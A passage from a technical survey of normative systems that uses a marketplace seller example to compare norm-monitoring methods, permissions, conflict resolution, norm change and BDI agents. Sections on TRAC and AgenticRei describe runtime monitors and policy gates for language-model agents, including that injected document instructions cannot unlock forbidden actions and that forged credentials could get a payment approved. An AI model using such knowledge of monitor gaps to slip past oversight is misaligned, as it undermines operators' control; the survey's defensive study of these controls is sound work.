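- Heathhedge ordered a bearing from Loylands, and the monitor recorded that it had used its permission.

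The scenarios show that the design works on simple cases, but they don't measure its speed or accuracy. Modgil and colleagues criticise their own choice of evidence in the first scenario, because Heathhedge could send the message without repairing the engine. The deadlines also differ, since the written contract requires repair in less than seven days and the network allows exactly seven.

The monitor explains a verdict by giving the label on the arrow it followed. So it could report that Heathhedge ordered from Cmans, but not that Loylands had run out of the part. Modgil and colleagues suggest adding networks for events such as deliveries of parts, only to help explain violations.

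### One norm for the monitor and the planner

If one programmer writes a norm into the marketplace's monitor and another writes it into a seller's planning software, the two programs may define violations differently. The notation that De Brito and colleagues borrowed addresses this problem by reducing each norm to LTL formulas, from which a designer can derive both monitoring rules and constraints on plans.

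The reduction accepts a trace in three cases:

1. The norm never becomes active.
2. The required condition holds from activation until the norm ends.
3. The condition fails, but the bearer completes the repair before its time limit.

For monitoring, five production rules move each norm instance between the states active, violated, deactivated and failed. They cover activation, violation, fulfilment, repair and failure to repair in time.

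For planning, the formula goes to TLPlan, which builds a plan one action at a time. TLPlan progresses the formula after each action and abandons any plan that makes it false. In preliminary tests with up to three norms, 15 norm instances and 20 actions, planning took less than a second in almost every case. These problems are small, so the results are weak evidence of how long planning would take for a seller with thousands of orders.

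A planner that uses this formula will accept a plan to dispatch late and refund the fee. If late dispatch is cheaper, the seller's agent may choose it, unless the designer also assigns a cost to the violation. *Planning in a normative system*, which also expresses some norms in LTL, covers both agents that want to comply fully and agents that weigh the effects of a violation.

The reduction simplifies the life cycle of a norm. The type of automaton it uses for LTL formulas has no loops through two or more states, so a violated instance can't become active again. To detect a second disclosure under N2, the monitor would need to create a new instance after the first.

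Researchers disagree about whether temporal logic can represent norms. Governatori argues that it is unsuitable for real norms, and that tools based on it rely on a superficial resemblance between temporal operators and obligations. *Expressibility of norms in temporal logic* replies to his argument. N1 and N4 show part of the difficulty. Joining them with "or" in one formula wrongly makes the refund an alternative to punctual dispatch, as the combined SCIFF rule does. LTL can still separate traces that comply with N1 from traces that don't, but the monitor has to record separately that the refund is a remedy for a violation.

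### Monitoring language-model agents with TRAC

TRAC, a method by Alamdari and colleagues, applies progression to agents built on language models. It reads only the agent's inputs and outputs, so an outside auditor can use it without access to the model. At each step, a labeller determines which basic statements are true, and progression then updates the formula. The labeller can be ordinary code or another language model. TRAC also stores the steps at which the formula changed, as evidence for its verdict. If the labels are correct, so are its verdicts of "satisfied" and "violated".

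They tested the method on logs from agents in three simulated environments: delivering packages by truck, cooking, and doing school science experiments. The constraints included delivering one package before another and examining an item in the step after picking it up. Some language models looked for violations by reading the log and judging it directly, while others only labelled each step and TRAC checked the timing.

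TRAC achieved the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and even small models used as labellers beat the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges the correct labels did not reliably help them, which suggests that they had trouble with timing as well as with recognising events.

The comparison favours TRAC somewhat. The researchers used TRAC with perfect labels to produce the correct answers, so its only possible errors were in labelling. Labelling accuracy was 98% or 99% in the science environment and 87% to 99% in cooking, but only 77% to 79% in the truck environment. For cooking and science, the researchers translated the constraints into LTL by hand, and any translation mistake would have counted against the judges.

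A second experiment tested timing alone, using made-up traces with obvious labels. The models had to decide whether one event followed another, with gaps of 1 to 1,000 steps between them. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 and fell to near chance. The strongest models handled this simple formula well, but when the formula had 16 branches, their accuracy also fell as the gap grew. Accuracy also fell as more constraints were added, up to 20 at once. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no tools, and stronger models are now available. A current model that can run code could call a program like TRAC itself.

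Plain TRAC stops being useful after the first violation, because a false formula stays false. The version in these tests therefore restarts the original formula after each verdict, which can hide repeated violations. Suppose the formula for N2 starts at payment, and the seller sends the address for order 2 to an advertiser at hour 30. The monitor reports a violation and restarts the formula. If the seller sends the address to a second advertiser at hour 40, the monitor misses it, because no payment has occurred since the restart. The designer can prevent this by having the labeller report at every step whether the order is paid for and not yet dispatched.

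Another version tries to prevent violations. It samples the agent's possible next three steps and intervenes if a violation looks likely. The researchers tested three interventions: choosing the best of five sampled outputs, reminding the agent of the remaining formula, and taking the next action from a copy of the model instructed only to follow the constraints. In 40 runs per method, at least one intervention reduced violations for every combination of model and environment, without a significant loss in task performance. But sampling requires extra calls to the model at each step, and the predictions leave out new information from the environment, such as a courier's reply.

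### Choosing between the methods

LTL counts steps in the event log, which don't correspond to fixed units of time such as hours. To measure time, the designer can add clock signals, as in the formula for N1, or use a logic with clocks. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2006), in *Monitoring of real-time properties*, extended their three verdicts to timed LTL, which can refer to the time since an event last occurred or until it next occurs. Monitors for timed LTL are harder to build because they cannot determine in advance when a future event will happen.

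A designer who can measure time exactly must still settle questions about what a norm means. Azzopardi, Pace and Schapachnik (2021), in *On the Specification and Monitoring of Timed Normative Systems*, include duration, conflicts and discharge among these. For example, if a buyer accidentally pays twice for an order, one dispatch should presumably discharge both duties. LTL gives this result automatically, because "F dispatch and F dispatch" means the same as "F dispatch".

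Data about many agents is harder to handle. Basic LTL has no variables, so every order needs its own statements and formula. In the truck experiment, the rule against loading a package more than once appears 12 times, once for each package it covers. Modgil and colleagues avoid this repetition by filling in the variables when they copy a network. Production rules and the event calculus also have variables, and they can compare records from different agents.

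| | Production rules | Event calculus | Automata and networks | LTL with progression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines in hours | Clock events | Clock events, or stated delays in RTEC→ | Time conditions on arrows, or timed LTL | Clock events |
| Many orders and agents | Variables and joins | Variables | One copy per norm instance | One formula per norm instance |
| Evidence for a verdict | Rules that fired and the facts they matched | Events that started or ended a period | Label on the arrow followed | Remaining formula and the steps that changed it |
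| Main cost | Matching facts and storing partial matches | Recomputing periods in each window | Building the automaton from a formula | Rewriting and simplifying at each event |

An automaton built from a formula is harder to interpret than a hand-made network, because its states no longer correspond to parts of the norm. Alamdari and colleagues chose progression partly for this reason. Progression also lets an operator add or remove a norm without rebuilding anything, but the software must simplify the formula after each event, or repeated duties will make it grow.

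For the marketplace, temporal logic suits the closing-time norm and N2, which mainly concern the order of events. N1 and N4 are easier to write in the event calculus because they involve hours, separate orders and a repair that depends on an earlier violation. To find sellers who were late more than twice in a year, the operator should query the stored log.

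## What do permissions do, and what happens when norms conflict or change?

At hour 5, the seller sends the address for order 1 to a courier. N2 forbids the seller to disclose that address, but N3 permits the seller to disclose it to the courier assigned to the order. All the methods described so far can compute a verdict on this message, but only after the designer decides how N3 affects N2.

An agent cannot violate a permission, so the only effect of N3 is to stop the monitor from reporting a violation of N2. Permissions matter even more in a system that blocks actions by default, because an agent there can do nothing without one. A designer can also attach a duty to a permission, such as requiring the agent to record each use of it.

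### Weak and strong permission

An agent has weak permission to do something if no norm forbids it, and strong permission if a norm expressly allows it. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew this distinction in 1963.

N2 ends when the seller dispatches the goods, so after hour 50 no marketplace norm prohibits the seller from selling the address for order 1 to an advertiser. The seller has weak permission to do this, although the marketplace probably never meant to allow it. N3 is a strong permission because somebody decided that couriers need addresses.

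The difference matters when the marketplace adds a norm. Suppose it announces at hour 55 that sellers must never disclose an address. The weak permission disappears immediately, since it was only the absence of such a rule. N3 remains but now conflicts with the new rule, and the marketplace has to decide which one prevails.

### Allowing or denying by default

A monitor needs a default for actions that no norm mentions. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, call the two options permissive closure (allow by default) and prohibitive closure (deny by default). They suggest denying by default for sensitive acts such as sharing a user's information, and allowing by default for simple ones such as walking or sitting.

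The defaults lead to different mistakes. If the designer of an allow-by-default system forgets a prohibition, sellers can sell addresses after dispatch and the monitor will report nothing. A forgotten permission in a deny-by-default system is easier to discover, because the system blocks a proper action and the seller complains. But avoiding this mistake means listing every legitimate action, down to printing labels and answering buyers' questions.

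Denying by default would also forbid the seller from dispatching the goods, even though N1 requires it, because none of the four norms permits dispatch. Olson and colleagues avoid this problem by treating every obligation as a permission too. To close the gap after dispatch, the marketplace could mix the defaults, denying messages that contain an address and allowing everything else.

### The verdict on the message at hour 5

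The monitor can reach its verdict in four steps:

1. The message contains the buyer's address, so it counts as disclosing the address to the recipient.
2. The buyer paid at hour 0 and the seller has not dispatched the goods, so N2 is in force for order 1.
3. The marketplace assigned a courier to order 1 at hour 3, and that courier is the recipient. N3 therefore applies.
4. N3 is an exception to N2, so the seller has not violated N2.

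The verdict depends on the third step. If the marketplace had assigned the courier at hour 6, the message at hour 5 would have been a violation, even after the assignment. If it had replaced the courier at hour 4, the message would also have been a violation, so the monitor must check who holds the assignment when the seller sends the message. The log records no courier for order 2, so the seller had no permission to disclose that address to anybody before dispatch.

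### Finding conflicts and deciding which norm prevails

Olson and colleagues sort conflicts into three types. In a direct conflict, two norms give opposite instructions about the same behaviour. In an indirect conflict, one behaviour is a special case of the other. N2 and N3 are an example, because disclosing an address to a courier is one way of disclosing it. In an intersecting conflict, the behaviours partly overlap. For instance, a patient may tell an assistant "You may share my medical records" and also "Do not upset my husband". These instructions conflict only when sharing a record would upset him.

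Lawyers have long used three principles to resolve conflicts:

| Principle | Norm that prevails | Result for N2 and N3 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | The one from the higher authority | None, because the marketplace issued both |
| Specificity | The narrower one | N3 |
| Recency | The newer one | None, if the marketplace published them together |

Preferring the more specific norm gives the intended answer here, but it cannot resolve the conflict about the medical records, because neither instruction is more specific than the other. A designer can also rank two particular norms directly, without a general principle.

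Defeasible logic, in which new information can overturn a conclusion, is a rule language built for such rankings. Governatori and Rotolo's *Changing Legal Systems* describes its three types of rule. A strict rule always gives its conclusion, a defeasible rule normally does, and a defeater only prevents the opposite conclusion. To prove a conclusion, the program must find a rule that supports it and check that every rule for the opposite either doesn't apply or loses to a stronger rule.

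N2 and N3 could look like this, where the double arrow marks a defeasible rule:

```
r2: awaiting_dispatch(O)  ⇒  not may_disclose(O, X)
r3: assigned(X, O)        ⇒  may_disclose(O, X)
r3 > r2
```

At hour 5 both rules apply, and r3 takes precedence. At hour 30 only r2 applies, because the advertiser is not an assigned courier. Without the last line, the program would prove neither conclusion at hour 5, and the outcome would depend on the default. A monitor that requires proof of a prohibition would accept the message, but a gate that requires proof of a permission would block it.

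A ranking can also vary over time. The second part of Governatori and Rotolo's *Changing Legal Systems* uses the example of water restrictions in South East Queensland in January 2007. Residents generally could not water their gardens, but odd-numbered houses could do so on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays, and even-numbered houses on Wednesdays, Fridays and Sundays. So on Tuesdays the permission for odd-numbered houses is stronger than the ban, while on Mondays it is weaker.

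### Combining specificity and recency

Olson and colleagues combine two of the principles to follow instructions one person gives over time. Suppose Karli says, "Do not share my medical records," and later allows an assistant to tell her husband about her prescriptions. The permission is narrower and newer, so it makes an exception to the ban. If she then repeats the general ban, the repeated ban cancels the exception. But a narrow ban limits a broad permission whichever came first, and when a ban and a permission only partly overlap, the ban prevails in the overlap.

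These rules suit a person who changes her mind but would be risky for a rulebook. If the marketplace corrected a spelling mistake in N2 and reissued it with a new date, N2 would become the newer norm and cancel N3, and the same message to the courier would then be a violation.

If N2 and N3 were published at the same moment, the deny-by-default version would accept the message to the courier and the allow-by-default version would forbid it, the reverse of what one would expect. In the deny-by-default version, a general ban cancels a narrower permission only if the ban came later, so N3 would survive. In the allow-by-default version, a permission limits a general ban only if the permission came later, so N2 would apply in full. Olson and colleagues' agent avoids this problem because it receives its norms one sentence at a time. A marketplace should explicitly rank N3 above N2 instead of relying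 on their timing.

Their agent, SocialBot, gave the expected answer in all 1,536 test dialogues. In one, a user called Plato says "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates" and then "You may share my preferences about juice". When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot declines to say. The dialogues were artificial, and the only action in them was sharing preferences. The result is good evidence that the program follows its rules, but not that those rules match what people mean.

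### Resolving conflicts by colouring a graph

Sometimes an agent cannot follow two norms at once. Suppose the marketplace adds N5, which requires a seller to send a buyer's address to a court if the court orders it. If the order arrives before dispatch, the seller must break either N2 or N5.

*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) describes a method that settles such conflicts before the agent starts work. The method draws each norm as a point and joins two points with a line if their norms conflict. It then gives joined points different colours, so norms of the same colour never conflict.

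The method also uses argumentation theory, the study of which claims survive when others attack them. Joyce treats each norm as an argument and each conflict as an attack in both directions. A set of arguments is admissible if its members don't attack each other and the set attacks every outside argument that attacks a member. Norms of one colour always form an admissible set, because they don't conflict with each other and, since attacks go both ways, each one attacks any norm that attacks it.

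To choose a colour, the program counts the conflicts that its norms win:

```
score(c) = number of pairs (v, w) such that
           v has colour c,
           v conflicts with w,
           and v outranks w
```

The designer decides whether "outranks" refers to authority, specificity or date. Joyce's formulas for the last two need correcting, because the recency formula favours the earlier norm and the specificity formula favours the norm with fewer conditions.

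With N5 added, the only line connects N2 and N5. (Joyce draws no line where a permission simply overrides another norm, so N3 has none.) The program might colour N1 to N4 red and N5 blue. A court has more authority than a marketplace, so blue scores 1 and red scores 0. The result then depends on which version of the method the designer uses:

| Version | What it keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ColourResolve | Only the norms of the best colour | N5 |
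| ColourResolveComplete | Also any norm that conflicts with none of those kept | N1, N3, N4, N5 |
| ColourCurtail | Every norm, with exceptions where norms conflict | All five, with an exception in N2 |

The first version would stop requiring sellers to dispatch goods because of an unrelated conflict about addresses. The second would let sellers give addresses to advertisers. Only the third suits the marketplace, and its exception should cover only the message to the court. In Joyce's general definition, the agent ignores the weaker norm whenever the stronger one applies and the agent can follow it. Read literally, this would also let the seller send the address to an advertiser while a court order was pending.

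Joyce tested ColourResolve on random conflicts among 16 norms. It kept more norms than a method that dropped conflicting norms at random, but fewer than an earlier method that searched for the largest admissible set. Joyce did not test the versions that add exceptions.

### AgenticRei: permissions with duties attached

AgenticRei is a system for controlling agents built on language models, which Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, published in June 2026. It builds on an older policy language called Rei. The software intercepts each tool call and each message to another agent, and handles it in three steps:

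1. It extracts who is acting, what the action is and what the action affects. It also collects any credentials, such as a manager's approval, and discards those from issuers the policy does not trust.
2. A reasoner returns one of three verdicts: permit, prohibit, or deny by default. If a permission has a duty attached, the reasoner returns the duty too.
3. The software either runs the action and adds the text of the duty to the result, or blocks the action and tells the agent which policy it would violate.

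An error, a timeout or a missing rule also leads to denial. The language model takes no part in the decision, so if a malicious instruction hidden in a document persuaded the agent to attempt a forbidden action, the software would still block it. But the software does not protect the agent's reasoning, so a deceived agent could still cause harm through actions that the policy permits.

In one example, an agent may install software on a managed computer, but must then notify the company's chief information security officer. The duty arises because the system permitted the installation. AgenticRei registers the duty with a deadline and raises an alarm if the agent does not fulfill it in time. The marketplace could attach a similar duty to N3, requiring sellers to tell a buyer which courier has the address.

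Unlike a permission that overrides a prohibition, a dispensation releases an agent from a duty, as T-NORM's exemptions do.

When two rules conflict, AgenticRei checks the policy for a named priority, which is a statement that one rule outranks another. For example, a company might forbid agents to export regulated data, but a higher-ranked permission lets them do so with a credential from the company's compliance authority. Because the priority is part of the policy, the company can control who may change it and an auditor can find it. Joshi and colleagues contrast this with two widely used policy engines: OPA, which resolves conflicts by the order in which it loads rules, and Cedar, in which a prohibition always defeats a permission. Under Cedar's approach, N2 would defeat N3 unless the designer wrote the courier exception into N2.

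Like T-NORM, AgenticRei uses OWL to apply a rule to a whole class of things. A ban on reading protected health information therefore covers treatment plans and any type of record that somebody adds to the class later. Somebody still has to classify each new type correctly.

### The payment example

Joshi and colleagues combine these features in a policy for an agent that makes payments. The agent must not make a high-value payment on its own. A permission lets it pay if it has a credential from the treasury authority. That permission carries a duty to file a report within 15 days with FinCEN, the US agency that collects reports on large cash transactions. A dispensation removes the duty if the other party is legally exempt from such reports. The policy therefore needs to rank the permission above the prohibition and the dispensation above the duty to report.

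| Payment | Treasury approval | Other party exempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value | No | Yes or no | Prohibited |
| High-value | Yes | No | Permitted, with a report due in 15 days |
| High-value | Yes | Yes | Permitted, with no report |
| Ordinary | No | Yes or no | Denied by default |

The last row is probably a mistake in the example. The only permission to make payments requires treasury approval, so the agent could not pay even a small bill without that approval. With approval, the reporting duty would apply to small payments too, because the permission does not mention the amount. The designer should add a second permission for ordinary payments. A deny-by-default system at least makes this kind of mistake obvious, because the agent's first small payment would fail.

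The example addresses a problem that Joshi and colleagues call authority creep, in which staff raise an agent's limits a little at a time until it makes large decisions that nobody approved as a whole. If the threshold for a high-value payment is part of the policy, raising it is a recorded policy change.

### Speed and limits of AgenticRei

In preliminary measurements on one machine, AgenticRei took less than 10 milliseconds per decision, including the search for attached duties. The reasoner took less than one millisecond of that, and communication between programs took most of the rest. The reasoner is fast partly because it works out the consequences of the class descriptions when it loads the policy.

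The policy store holds the norms but not the history of each order, so for the message at hour 5, the extraction step would have to supply that history: the buyer had paid, the seller had not dispatched the goods, and the marketplace had assigned this courier. Collecting those facts could take longer than making the decision.

AgenticRei is still a prototype. It simulates credentials by comparing the issuer's name with the trusted issuers in the policy and does not check digital signatures, so anyone who could insert a false credential could get a forbidden payment approved. Its developers are still working on connecting it to the software companies use to run agents. They demonstrate it through examples and do not test its accuracy on a larger set of policies.

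The software also cannot make an agent carry out a duty. It can guarantee that the duty to file a report exists from the moment the payment goes through, but after that it only tracks the deadline. Joshi and colleagues have not settled what should count as proof that a duty was carried out. They propose signed receipts, such as one from FinCEN confirming that it received the report.

### Shortening a deadline while orders are open

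Conflicts can also arise between an old version of a norm and a new one. Suppose that at hour 40 the marketplace cuts the deadline in N1 from 48 hours to 24. The buyers have paid for both orders by then, and the seller has dispatched neither. The announcement must specify which orders the change covers:

| Change covers | Order 1 (paid at 0, dispatched at 50) | Order 2 (paid at 20, dispatched at 60) |
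|---|---|---|
| New orders only | Violation at hour 48, refund on time | Fulfilled |
| Open orders, with 24 hours counted from payment | Violation at hour 40, refund six hours late | Violation at hour 44, no refund |
| Open orders, with 24 hours counted from the change | Violation at hour 48, refund on time | Fulfilled |
| Past conduct | Violation at hour 24, refund 22 hours late | Violation at hour 44, no refund |

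In the first row, both orders keep their original deadlines.

In the second row, the new deadline for order 1 is hour 24, which has already passed when the marketplace announces it, so the seller is in violation immediately. N4 then requires a refund by hour 64, but the refund comes at hour 70. The seller has four hours to dispatch order 2 and misses that deadline too. It then owes a second refund by hour 68, but the log doesn't contain one.

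In the third row, the seller gets time to adapt because the marketplace counts 24 hours from the change, which gives both orders a new deadline of hour 64. The marketplace should keep an order's old deadline if it is earlier, because otherwise order 1 would get more time than it had before. Order 1 therefore stays due by hour 48, and order 2 becomes due by hour 64.

The last row dates the violation of order 1 to hour 24, so the refund was due by hour 48. The seller could not have known about either deadline until hour 40. A change that applies to past conduct also covers closed orders. If the seller dispatched an order last week after 30 hours, the seller complied at the time but would now have a violation on its record, and the refund deadline would already have passed.

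The third option is the fairest of those that affect open orders, because the seller learns of each new deadline while there is still time to meet it.

### Abrogation and annulment

Removing a norm raises the same question about the past. Abrogation removes it from now on, and annulment removes it as if it had never existed. Gómez-Sebastià, Álvarez Napagao and colleagues (2012), in *Towards runtime support for norm change from a monitoring perspective*, add both operations to the seven-rule monitor described earlier, along with two ways of introducing a norm:

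| | From now on | Also for the past |
|---|---|---|
| Add a norm | Prospective promulgation | Retroactive promulgation |
| Remove a norm | Abrogation | Annulment |

Suppose the marketplace removes N1 at hour 55. If it abrogates the norm, later payments create no duty to dispatch within 48 hours, but existing instances continue. The seller still owes a refund for order 1 and must still dispatch order 2 by hour 68. If it annuls the norm, the monitor deletes both instances, and the seller no longer has to refund order 1 or dispatch order 2. If the annulment comes after hour 70, the marketplace should also return the delivery fee that the seller refunded.

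Annulment is more drastic, but abrogation can produce absurd results. Gómez-Sebastià and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Spain's smoking laws. Under the 2005 law, bars larger than 100 square metres had to provide a separate smoking area. The 2011 law banned smoking areas in all bars. If the legislature only abrogates the old law, a large bar that never built a smoking area must still build one to repair its violation, then remove it because it violates the new law. Annulling the old law avoids this.

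A monitor can treat a change of deadline as a removal followed by an addition. Suppose the designer abrogates the 48-hour version of N1 and promulgates the 24-hour version prospectively. In this system, a prospective norm ignores violations caused by past events, but past events can still activate it, because facts such as "the buyer has paid" remain true. The 24-hour version would therefore apply to both open orders, as in the second row of the earlier table. Existing instances of the 48-hour version would also remain, so the seller could violate both versions for order 1 and owe two refunds. To cover only new orders, the designer should make the new version apply only to payments made after hour 40.

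Retroactive promulgation takes the most work because a second monitor has to process every event since the beginning, so the marketplace must have kept the whole log. Gómez-Sebastià and colleagues expect few systems to need this operation, since it can create huge numbers of violations and many countries' constitutions forbid retroactive laws. In their presentation, they list testing the system's efficiency as future work.

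### Keeping old versions of the rules

When a norm is annulled, other norms may still support some of its consequences. Governatori and Rotolo give an example in which A is a fact and three rules say that A leads to B, B leads to C, and A leads to C. If the program annuls the first rule by deleting B and everything that follows from B, it wrongly deletes C, which still follows directly from A. Similarly, a seller might owe a refund both under N4 and under a separate promise to the buyer. After annulling a norm, the monitor should therefore recompute the duties from the norms that remain.

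Some effects of a norm may also outlast its abrogation. Suppose a law classes people with incomes below 5,000 euros as needy, and needy people can live in a council house for free. The next year, a new law lowers the limit to 3,000 euros and gives needy people medical aid. Lawyers may argue that somebody with an income of 4,000 euros keeps the house but does not qualify for the aid. A monitor that stored only the label "needy" could not distinguish eligibility for the house from eligibility for the aid.

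Governatori and Rotolo conclude that a program must keep successive versions of the rules. Each version has its own timeline, so a query needs two times, one to select the version and one for the moment in question. In their tax example, a rule sets the top rate at 50% from 1 January, and a change on 15 February reduces it to 30%. An employee who files a return on 20 January gets the 50% rate, and one who files after 15 February gets the 30% rate.

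If N1 is changed retroactively, an auditor could ask whether order 1 was late at hour 30. It was not late under the version in force at that hour, but it was under the version adopted at hour 40. The marketplace needs both answers to correct the seller's record without accusing the seller of ignoring a deadline that did not exist. AgenticRei partly supports this by storing a digital fingerprint of the policy with each decision. To reproduce the decision in full, it would also have to store the facts that came with the request.

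### Revising norms that fail their purpose

A designer can plan some changes in advance. Governatori and Rotolo use meta-rules, whose conclusions are themselves rules. The marketplace could use one to extend the dispatch deadline in bad weather:

```
storm_warning  ⇒  ( pay(O)  ⇒  dispatch(O) within 72 hours )
```

The designer must also rank the new rule above the usual N1, or the seller would still have to meet the 48-hour deadline.

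Other changes are harder to foresee. A speed limit that keeps traffic safe and moving in normal weather may not do so in a storm, even if every driver obeys it. Designers can rarely predict how well a norm will work in every condition, so some researchers propose that systems evaluate their norms at runtime and revise those that do not achieve their purpose.

This requires data on outcomes as well as compliance. N1 is presumably meant to get goods to buyers promptly, so the marketplace could compare complaints about orders dispatched on time with complaints about orders dispatched late. If most complaints concern late dispatches, stronger enforcement might help. If buyers complain just as often when the seller dispatched on time, the couriers may be causing the delays, and a shorter deadline for sellers would achieve little. The marketplace should make this comparison separately for ordinary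 weeks, holidays and storms.

Such comparisons can mislead. Careful sellers may both dispatch quickly and pack their goods well, so their buyers would complain less even if N1 had no effect. The marketplace could get better evidence by trying the 24-hour deadline on a random selection of new orders before applying it to all of them.

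## How does an agent turn a norm into beliefs and goals?

A monitor checks the seller's agent from outside, but the agent's developer has to make it act on N1 to N4, or at least take account of the consequences of violating them. Most research on this uses BDI agents, which programmers write in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires (or goals) are states it wants to bring about, and intentions are plans it has committed to. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff published a formal model of BDI agents in 1991, and programmers can now write them in languages such as Jason and 2APL.

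### The BDI cycle

The programmer gives the agent a library of plans. As Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, explain, each plan has a goal it serves, a context condition that must be true before the agent can use it, and a body. The body can contain actions, changes to beliefs, and further goals. The agent then repeats a cycle:

1. It reads new events and updates its beliefs.
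2. It finds the plans that serve its current goals.
3. It discards those whose context conditions are false.
4. It selects one of the remaining plans for each goal and adds it to its intentions.
5. It carries out the next step of an intention.

When the buyer pays for order 1, the seller's agent might adopt the goal of completing the order. One plan ships the item from the warehouse, and its context condition is that the item is in stock. Another plan orders the item from a supplier first. Nothing in the cycle refers to N1, so the agent could choose the slower plan without considering the deadline, and miss it.

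### From a norm to a goal

An agent must believe that N1 exists before it can take it into account. The marketplace can tell the agent directly. Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, also list indirect ways to learn of a norm, such as seeing other agents receive sanctions or copying what most of them do. A new seller might infer N1 after noticing that late sellers refund the delivery fee.

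The agent must then believe that the norm applies now. It compares the activation condition with its beliefs and creates a norm instance. A monitor does much the same, but it uses the marketplace's log, which can differ from the agent's beliefs. If the payment message for order 1 never reaches the seller, the monitor has an active instance but the seller doesn't, so the seller will violate N1 without having decided to.

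Next, the agent decides whether to adopt the norm. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, argue for representing obligations, norms and desires separately from goals, which allows the agent to make this decision. Keeping them separate also helps if the marketplace later removes N1, because the agent can tell which of its goals came from the norm and which it had anyway.

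An adopted obligation becomes a goal with a deadline, here "order 1 dispatched by hour 48". An adopted prohibition becomes a filter on plans, so before committing to one, the agent checks whether any step would disclose the address to someone who should not have it.

The decision is difficult only when the norm conflicts with something the agent wants. Suppose order 1 is for the seller's last item of its kind, and a dealer has promised to make an offer for it at hour 50. The seller wants to keep the item until then, in case the offer is high enough to justify cancelling the order, but then it cannot dispatch by hour 48. If it waits and the offer is low, it will dispatch at hour 50, as the seller in the log did.

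### Obligations that compete with desires

In *The BOID architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) add obligations as a fourth component beside beliefs, intentions and desires. Each component consists of rules, and the rules' conclusions can conflict. Under the seller's rules, the payment creates an obligation to dispatch the item by hour 48, and the dealer's promise creates a desire to keep it.

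The agent resolves the conflict by ranking the rules. A "social" agent ranks obligations above desires and dispatches on time, while a "selfish" agent ranks desires first and waits for the dealer. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) classifies agents by how they resolve such conflicts. Broersen and colleagues also include feedback loops, so that the agent considers all the effects of an action before committing to it. The selfish seller could work out that waiting leads to a late dispatch, which leads to a refund.

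These types ignore how much is at stake. A purely selfish seller would break N1 to gain one cent, and a purely social one would follow it however large the loss. The programmer can rank individual rules more finely, but has to do so in advance. Criado and colleagues criticise BOID for this, and for covering only obligations. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Zohreh Shams and colleagues review several designs and regard BOID as mainly of historical interest because it is complicated to implement and takes a lot of computation. But research on it has continued, and *BOID\** (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) extends it as part of a project to make explicit why an agent adopts a goal and forms an intention.

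### Adding goals and suppressing plans

In Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck's approach, norms change the agent's options. An obligation adds a goal, and a prohibition suppresses the plans that would violate it. They implemented this in AgentSpeak(L), the language Jason is based on, which they extended so that an agent can inspect and change its own plans.

N1 would add the goal of dispatching order 1, and N2 would suppress any plan that sends the address to an advertiser. If the seller has one general plan for sending an address to any recipient, N2 must suppress only its use for advertisers, because suppressing the whole plan would also stop the message to the courier, which N3 allows.

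According to Winikoff and colleagues, an agent with this design cannot deliberately violate a norm. The marketplace may want that, but the seller's owner might not. The design also ignores how long plans take, so the seller cannot use it to work out that waiting until hour 50 rules out a dispatch by hour 48.

### Graded beliefs and norms

The agent may be unsure whether a norm exists or applies. n-BDI, the design by Criado and colleagues, gives every belief, desire and norm a degree between 0 and 1. The agent can both want something and be averse to it, as long as the two degrees add up to no more than 1.

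Suppose the seller has inferred N1 from other sellers' refunds and gives it a degree of 0.8. It is 0.9 certain that the buyer has paid and fully certain that the duty has not expired. With equal weights, these three values average 0.9, which measures the evidence that N1 is active. The agent then scores compliance. An egoist, one of the paper's examples, gives a score of 1 if it has any desire for what the norm requires and 0 otherwise. The degree of the norm instance is the average of the evidence and compliance scores, so it is 0.95 for a seller with some desire to dispatch and 0.45 for a seller with none.

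Before acting on the instance, the agent checks how well it fits with its beliefs and other norms. It treats them all as points in a graph, joined by positive or negative links, and divides them into an accepted set and a rejected set to satisfy the strongest combination of links. The agent also uses this process to drop old norms, because its rules can add a norm instance but not delete one. Once the seller believes a duty has expired, support for that instance weakens and the agent can reject it.

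If the agent accepts an obligation, it updates its desires:

```
new desire   = max(degree of the norm, old desire)
new aversion = min(old aversion, 1 - new desire)
```

Because of the dealer, the seller has an aversion of 0.7 to dispatching now. If it also has a slight desire of 0.1 to dispatch, the norm raises that desire to 0.95 and cuts the aversion to 0.05. If it has no such desire, the desire becomes 0.45 and the aversion 0.55, so it remains more averse than willing. A difference of 0.1 in the initial desire reverses the outcome because the egoist's score depends on neither the strength of the desire nor the aversion. A designer could use a smoother score. The designer also chooses the weights, and the paper reports no experiments that would help to set them.

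A prohibition does the opposite, raising the aversion and limiting the desire. A permission doesn't change any desires and only competes with the norm it makes an exception to.

### Priorities and deadlines

None of these three designs calculates whether the agent has time to do everything. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, added this to the 2APL language, and called the result N-2APL. An outside organisation works out when a norm applies and sends the agent an event. For order 1, it would be:

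```
obligation(seller, dispatched(order1), 48, refund_due)
```

The agent adds "dispatched(order1)" to its goals, with a deadline of hour 48. The last term is the sanction, and the importance of avoiding it determines the priority of the goal. The programmer supplies a ranking of goals and sanctions, along with the time each plan takes. A plan can meet its deadline if:

```
next start + total duration - time already spent ≤ deadline
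```

Some plans cannot run at the same time, such as dispatching an item and keeping it for the dealer. Suppose that dispatching takes 2 hours, keeping the item takes 50, and the deadline is hour 50. Whichever plan the seller carries out first, the second would end at hour 52, two hours late, so the seller can complete only one of them by the deadline.

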